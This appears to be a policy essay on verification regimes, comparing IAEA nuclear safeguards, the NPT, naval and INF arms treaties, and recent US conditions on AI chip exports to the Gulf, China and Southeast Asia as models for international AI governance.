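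Many buyers saw nuclear power as a shortcut to prosperity and resented the conditions attached to buying it. India helped write the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and tried to weaken its safeguards. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The main suppliers then began to agree on common conditions for their exports.

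The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, had by then turned separate sales into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the parties to help one another obtain it. The five countries that had exploded a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but those that joined had to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

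Both superpowers wanted the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened them, France and China had recently become nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep the bomb from West Germany. Other industrial countries worried that inspectors would steal their secrets or slow down their plants. Nuclear-weapon states eased the fear of unfair competition by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but they kept their weapons programmes closed to the IAEA.

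### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

A country under NPT safeguards declares its nuclear facilities, describes their design and reports how much nuclear material each one holds. The operators keep accounts of what arrives, leaves and remains. IAEA inspectors check these accounts against the material by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras monitor the material and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so the inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

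Inspectors look for diversion, which means moving a good from its permitted use or user to a forbidden one. They aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines in its 2022 glossary as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. How soon they should notice depends on how much work the material still needs before it can be used in a bomb. The time limits below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the agency can relax them for countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

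| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Time limit for noticing a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium outside used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) outside used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
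| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the government secretly empties four of them. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a removal. To have that chance of finding at least one empty can, inspectors must check 44 cans chosen at random. If the government instead took the same amount by removing 200 grams from each of 40 cans, checking five random cans would be enough, but inspectors would have to measure each one precisely enough to notice that a tenth of the plutonium was missing. In practice, inspectors make quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a few.

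Factories that handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid are harder to check. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has taken any. Inspectors therefore also need cameras, seals and knowledge of the plant's design. To avoid accusing honest operators, the IAEA usually sets its statistical tests to raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time.

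The time limits have a weakness, because a country that had plutonium metal and had prepared everything else could make the parts for a bomb in 7 to 10 days, and inspectors who came once a month might find out too late. Critics also think the quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their size, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore calculates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. The IAEA had only about $150 million for all its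 verification work in 2022, so its definition of a dangerous amount depends partly on what its members will pay for.

Even so, Baker found no case up to 2023 of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under NPT safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb looked for ways to avoid inspection instead.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the facilities it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting.

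The inspectors had missed it because the system concentrated on declared material. When governments designed NPT safeguards, they expected their intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and doubted that most countries could build one. Many governments would also have refused to let inspectors go wherever they liked.

After 1991 the IAEA started to use powers it already had, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, to gain wider powers. A country that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice.

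The protocol is voluntary, and each country has to approve it separately. By 2021, 132 countries had both the protocol and full NPT safeguards in force, but the IAEA was still examining whether 60 of them had any undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA also relies heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look. The protocol has had few real tests. Inspectors using it in Iran found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites but could not establish exactly what had happened there.

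In their first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, inspectors found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Years of negotiation followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it sets no penalties for violations. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, but otherwise it can do little more than stop its own assistance and ask for equipment back.

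Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT as non-nuclear states. None acquired one while still a member. This may not be entirely due to inspections, since many members may never have wanted a bomb. Fischer, who worked for the IAEA for more than 20 years, thought a country's security needs mattered more in the end than suppliers' controls. Safeguards probably helped most where a country had already decided against the bomb and wanted its neighbours to believe it.

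Inspections also made it easier to sell nuclear technology, because suppliers could show that a civilian project was not secretly helping a weapons programme. This was a stronger reason to accept foreign inspectors than product safety usually is, because a supplier cannot undo the sale of a reactor once its plutonium has gone into a bomb, while a hospital can stop using faulty software.

### Accidents and the industry's reputation

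Nuclear companies also had reason to worry about one another's safety. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, although it released little radiation. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. AI companies may likewise worry that a disaster at one of them could hurt the others.

The nuclear industry was already declining before the accidents, which harmed it further. American electricity companies ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 and only a handful a year from 1975, well before Three Mile Island. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly, while reactors became more expensive and interest rates rose. Three Mile Island then led to stricter safety rules, which delayed plants already under construction and raised their costs. According to Fischer, demand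 for new reactors in most Western countries had fallen sharply by the early 1980s and dropped almost to zero after Chernobyl.

Chernobyl's effect also depended on politics. Fischer (2003) writes that Italy abandoned three nearly finished plants and eventually closed all its others, while the slowdown was milder in the Soviet Union and its successor states, which had suffered most from the accident. Italians were able to vote against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. France, which relied on it much more heavily, kept finishing reactors into the 1990s.

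The comparison with AI is therefore weaker than it first appears. The accidents made existing problems worse for an industry with one main product, electricity, which customers could also get from coal or gas. AI companies sell many products. If an AI system controlling a power grid caused a disaster, hospitals might still use AI to read scans. Some customers might switch to a competitor with a better safety record. An accident that made people fear all advanced AI would be more like Chernobyl.

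Concern about a shared reputation also produced much weaker checks than concern about weapons. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping when accidents happen. Reactor safety remained mainly a national responsibility. A later treaty requires countries to report on their plants and answer other members' questions, but gives foreign inspectors no right to enter.

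Fischer noticed that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance while things went well, and gave it a larger role after accidents or discoveries of cheating. AI companies and their governments may likewise resist outside checks until something goes badly wrong. A modest inspection system already in place would then help, because governments could expand it quickly instead of designing one during a crisis.

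### Offering AI in return for restraint

Several proposals would apply something like the nuclear bargain to AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would help countries adopt similar rules for frontier AI and would monitor how countries apply them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a joint project to develop advanced AI, which would give countries that could not compete alone some influence over the technology and a share of its benefits.

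These proposals respond partly to a fear that AI will make rich countries richer and leave others behind. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour, which AI could make less valuable. These countries might also come to depend on foreign AI for important services, with little say in how it works. Governments that control the technology could then demand political favours, as some oil exporters have done. Harack and colleagues add that growing inequality between countries could lead to instability and even conflict.

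Leading countries could share chips, data and training, give others access to finished AI systems, or pay them part of the profits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an international body that would buy or develop AI for people whom companies serve badly, for instance by working with local businesses and subsidising access. Some of this sharing could start without a comprehensive agreement. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data that help to prevent satellite collisions, because everyone who uses space benefits. Countries might share tools for defending against cyberattacks or detecting epidemics for the same reason.

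Dennis and colleagues also discuss a more demanding deal, similar to Eisenhower's, in which countries would get these benefits only if they followed safety rules and kept dangerous models from spreading. Such a deal might slow an AI race without helping the countries that most need the money. The leading countries would gain most from paying a country that could soon build frontier AI itself. The poorest countries have little AI development to give up, so they would have to offer something else, such as diplomatic support.

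The kind of benefit offered also matters, because sharing technology can make a country more willing to compete. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 100 to a country that is behind. It has a 10 per cent chance of winning and would have to spend 8 to compete, so competing is worth 2 on average. If the leader reliably offers it 5 to stay out, it should accept. But if the leader offers technology that raises the country's chance of winning to 20 per cent, competing becomes worth 12, and a benefit worth 5 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues warn of this effect, which some formal models of AI races also predict.

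Giving a country money avoids the problem, unless the country spends it on its own AI project. Monitored access to an AI model that stays on the leader's computers may also avoid it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests this option alongside money. The leader can see how others use the model and cut them off if they break the rules. But that control also makes the receiving country dependent, and the leader might use that control for an unrelated purpose or stop sharing once it has won the race.

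The United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station, but a 1978 American law required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those unrelated to American exports. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over as the supplier. A country that gave up its own AI programme would want an alternative supplier too, or at least a stock of chips that nobody could switch off.

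Such a deal would be easier for the receiving country to check than for the leading country. The receiving country can see whether the money has arrived or the model works, while the leading country has to find out whether the other has a secret AI project, which is the problem inspectors failed to solve in Iraq.

### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic that inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to large AI data centres. Governments would have to reveal where their chips are, but nearly all of them already disclose the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only the development of the largest models. That estimate excludes the cost of designing and building the equipment. Governments would also first need inspection methods that did not expose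 companies' secrets.

The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors. Governments later extended them to all declared facilities and, after Iraq, to the search for undeclared ones. Early on, governments would have rejected unannounced inspections as a violation of sovereignty. Changes that the IAEA could make by majority vote came years sooner than those that national parliaments had to approve. An AI agency could therefore start with a few large data centres, as long as its founding agreement let it adopt new methods without a new treaty.

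One objection to the analogy is that chips have many lawful uses. If 8 kg of plutonium is still in its sealed container, nobody has made a bomb with it, but a chip can help to train a forbidden model without leaving its declared data centre. Counting chips therefore shows only how much computing a country could do. To learn what it has done, inspectors would need something like the fingerprinting hardware that Harack and colleagues propose.

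There is no agreed AI equivalent of a significant quantity either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties that would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same quantities for enriched uranium since at least 1980.

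AI models are also harder to safeguard because they can be copied. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is stolen because the owner has less of it, but someone who steals a model leaves the original in place and can make as many copies as they like. The Soviet Union could ask for its used fuel back, but a country that has released a model for anyone to download cannot recall it. According to Harack and colleagues, people can adapt and run large open models on ordinary hardware costing only thousands of dollars. Safeguards could still limit who builds the most capable new models, but they would do little about models already in circulation.

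Private ownership of AI also weakens the bargain. In the 1950s the US government controlled the nuclear secrets it was offering, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and want to sell access to them. By January 2025 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were already available in most countries, without those countries' governments having promised anything in return. A government could make its companies withdraw these services from countries that refused to cooperate, but the companies would lose revenue and foreign competitors might take their customers. The most advanced chips give governments more leverage, because fewer companies can make them and exporters already need licences for some sales.

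The nuclear bargain was also designed to restrain some countries more than others. The NPT mainly stopped more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The existing nuclear powers kept theirs and decided which of their civilian plants to open to inspection. Fischer writes that the IAEA was essentially irrelevant to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union for nearly forty years. A similar bargain over AI might persuade countries that are behind not to build dangerous systems, but the United States and China, which lead the field, would need a separate agreement to restrain each other.

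## AI chips sold on conditions

The United States now sells AI chips to some buyers only if they accept conditions on how the chips are used, much as it once did with nuclear reactors. The main supplier, Nvidia, is an American company, and US export rules still apply to its chips after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence and who gets one.

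### Chips for the Gulf

The United States used to block large sales of AI chips to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would end up in China. That changed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a partnership on AI. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would lead a group building a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the full campus could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) commits the project to American security standards.

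The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $1 billion according to Business Recorder. Humain had said that same day that it planned to buy 600,000. The Emirati ambassador in Washington had announced that the campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). At Heim's ratio of about 2 kilowatts a chip, G42's 35,000 chips would use only about 70 megawatts.

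The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS would monitor compliance. The statement did not specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish them. Until it does, other countries won't know what they would have to prove to get the same treatment.

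The UAE's access became much broader in July 2026, when BIS issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register. The rule lets the Emirati government, G42, its cloud business Core42 and eight American companies receive any number of advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone else there still needs one. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities to prevent diversion. In explaining the decision, BIS praised the UAE's export controls, but also its help in the war against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. A poorer country with equally good controls might not have got the same terms.

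American ownership also serves as an assurance, because the US government can question an American company's managers and fine it at home, so it has less need of inspectors abroad. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, of which up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

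The official announcements give the number of chips approved, not the number delivered. Some chips have clearly arrived in Saudi Arabia, where by September 2026 Humain was running one service on Nvidia's B300 systems and another on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Humain then expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In early November, EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) described G42 as still preparing its huge project.

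### What the seller needs to know

A buyer might resell a chip, rent it to a rival of the United States or let a hostile army use it. Checking for each requires different evidence.

| What the seller fears | What could reassure it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resale or smuggling | Site visits, stock records, chips that report their location | A rival rents the chip where it stands |
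| Remote use by a rival | Reports on customers and their owners | A customer hides behind an intermediary |
| Military use | Declarations of purpose, records of what the chips calculated | An army later adopts a civilian model |

Software can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, and mainland China is farther away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay.

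On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the server reads data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. For newer chips, it also provides cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

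Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But it has given no timetable for the software requirement and has not explained how it will establish location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either.

### The checks Congress wants

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, company declarations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

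In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's decision to require its own software makes Foster's account easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether the software would withstand a smuggler who controls the server it runs on.

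Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it mentions periodic inspections without saying that they must be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection about inspections is a good one, because an operator that had sold some of its chips could borrow others before an announced visit. Inspectors could catch this by checking each chip's identity, unless the operator had only lent out the originals and could get them back in time.

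Two related bills would restrict sales rather than check them. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including sales by companies in allied countries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add all three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

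### Renting chips instead of buying them

A location check does not show who is using a chip. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for" companies headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether this covered renting the chips. Chip imports then rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporting the chips to a Chinese-headquartered company required a licence wherever that company operated (Wise, 2026). Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips owned by others.

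A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It aims to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for all AI. A licence is now required if a data centre anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards this limit.

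Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H200s and serves local banks. If it later rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved. Companies that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

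BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who its users are and who owns them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. An honest operator with poor records could therefore lose its supply of chips.

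The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These figures could reveal missing chips, since a site that uses far less power than its declared stock would need may not have all of it, but they would not identify the people renting the chips.

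The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The AI Overwatch Act contains its own provisions on remote access, so Congress may settle the matter.

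### Licensed sales to China

For most of 2026 the United States also allowed some sales to China itself. In January it stopped refusing licences by default for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay chip deliveries to American customers, and that the product will give China no more than half the computing power it has given customers in the United States. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Buyers that rent out the chips need permission to pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users.

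An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves. The tests show only whether the chips match their description in the application. What happens after delivery depends mainly on the buyer's security and its checks on users. BIS can confirm the exporter's claims by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require American inspections in China. A buyer that lent its chips to the army for a few nights would be hard to catch.

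The trade never became large by Nvidia's standards. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips, had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

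### Could better checks replace bans?

A ban treats honest and dishonest buyers alike, and better checks could help the seller tell them apart. Suppose a sale brings the United States 10 units of benefit in profits and influence, while diversion would do 100 units of harm. If there is a 20 per cent chance of diversion, the sale has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10, and a ban makes sense. If location checks and inspections cut the chance to 5 per cent, the expected value rises to 10 − 5 = 5. The United States then gains from allowing the sale, and the buyer gets its chips. This reasoning suits countries such as Malaysia, where the main American worry is that someone else will get the computing power.

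Selling chips on conditions works less well when the buyer is a rival. Suppose that even permitted use by Chinese companies would harm the United States by 15, because it would help them catch up in frontier AI. The sale is then worth 10 − 15 = −5 even if nobody diverts any chips. Better verification cannot change that result, because it removes only the risk of forbidden use. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, take roughly this position. In a joint statement reported in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), they call for cutting off the various ways China gets advanced chips.

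Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the H200 policy in January, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) makes a similar argument against the new bills. Its writer voted as a congressman in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the bills would have the same effect on AI chips, and notes that Huawei, China's leading chip supplier, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

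Huawei's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had approved. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). American restrictions may have strengthened China's wish to be self-sufficient, but that wish remained after some were lifted. The satellite example is more relevant to the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where governments are still choosing whose technology to build on.

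The realistic alternative to checked sales is a ban that some buyers evade. Numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to a study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns do not show whether location checks would have helped, since a developer could have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

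### What buyers fear

A buyer that proves good behaviour is still not guaranteed supply. Almost all of the UAE's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Humain buys from all three companies, which protects it if Nvidia runs short but not if the US government withdraws its approval.

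The clause about G42 becoming American threatens Emirati control more directly, but BIS has not explained what the clause means. G42 might have to register in the United States, sell a majority of its shares to an American company, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring the company. If that fails, the UAE would have to choose between control of its leading AI company and that company's easiest route to chips.

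Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf states will gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York. These investments give American companies a reason to argue for good relations with the UAE. They also put more Emirati property where the US government could freeze it in a dispute.

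Buyers may also distrust the devices that check them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American politicians called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or switches for disabling them. Fleet Intelligence's program only reads data, and buyers can examine its public code. But they cannot easily rule out a hidden function in the chip itself. A future system could also combine location checks with a lock that stops chips from working outside an approved country.

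Even an accurate location report can be dangerous in a war, because an enemy that obtained a foreign company's list of chip locations could use it to choose targets. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centre sites in the UAE, and some customers' data may be permanently lost. This is another example of the transparency-security tradeoff, although the UAE has accepted much of the risk because it trusts the United States more than it trusts Iran.

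### Conditions that only one side can change

The arrangements with the Gulf states contain promises on both sides, but the United States can change the export rules alone. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, and four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the scheme in the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries took effect the day it was published, and affected companies had 60 days afterwards to comment.

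One-sided conditions are easier to enforce than a treaty because the seller can refuse the next order without an international court ruling or a Security Council vote. This threat works especially well for chips, since a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier must replace them every few years. It is weaker against a buyer that can switch to Huawei or already has enough computing power for a forbidden project.

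The checks are also one-sided: American officials can look into how the UAE uses its chips, but the UAE has no right to inspect American data centres. Nor does the United States accept any limit on its own AI in return. Buyers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology, while G42's permission expires. An agreement between the United States and China could not work this way. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's software as proof of what American companies were doing, and the United States could not use that software to count Huawei's chips.

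## Arms treaties with and without inspectors

Rivals that limit each other's weapons cannot punish a breach by refusing to sell the next shipment, as trading partners can, so they need another way to find out whether the limits hold. Governments have sometimes let foreign inspectors stand at the gates of their missile factories, but they have also signed important treaties without any inspectors.

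### Battleships in plain sight

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of new battleships that they could hardly afford. In 1921 the navy took nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years. They scrapped dozens of ships, some unfinished.

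The countries found it easier to agree to stop building warships than to agree on the ratio between their fleets. Even when both sides would gain from a deal, each wants the best terms it can get. Perry World House traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

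John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments usually pursue several at once. At the Washington Naval Conference, for example, the United States saved money and also preserved its naval lead over Japan.

The treaty had no inspectors because the governments involved saw little need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. The Americans and French largely agreed. A navy might build a slightly overweight ship without being caught, but the Admiralty thought such small violations hardly mattered.

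This confidence was mostly justified. Several Japanese cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, but no country secretly built a battleship. Spending on large warships stayed down for more than a decade. However, the navies competed in smaller ships instead, so a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too.

The treaty ended after Japan openly withdrew. Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. In 1937 it began building, behind screens, the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. American intelligence underestimated the ship's size and guns until well into the Second World War. A government could therefore hide how powerful a battleship was, but not that it was building one.

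### A scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with weapons that were much easier to hide. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in western Europe. From 1983 the United States placed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. In a crisis, a government with so little warning might wrongly believe an attack had begun and fire its own missiles.

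The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Satellites could count fixed missile silos but could easily miss small launchers that moved at night. The United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first round of talks. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar.

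The solution was to inspect much less. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked the same. American inspectors watched the factory gate and used an X-ray scanner to measure the second stage of missiles inside their closed containers. This showed whether a missile was an SS-20 without revealing the rest of its design. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a factory in Utah. Other teams watched missiles being destroyed and visited declared bases at short notice.

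Both governments knew that a few missiles might escape these checks. According to Coe and Vaynman, a total ban generally needs closer monitoring than a high limit, because the first few weapons change the balance of power most. The INF Treaty was an exception, since each side still had thousands of other nuclear weapons and a few hidden missiles would have made little difference.

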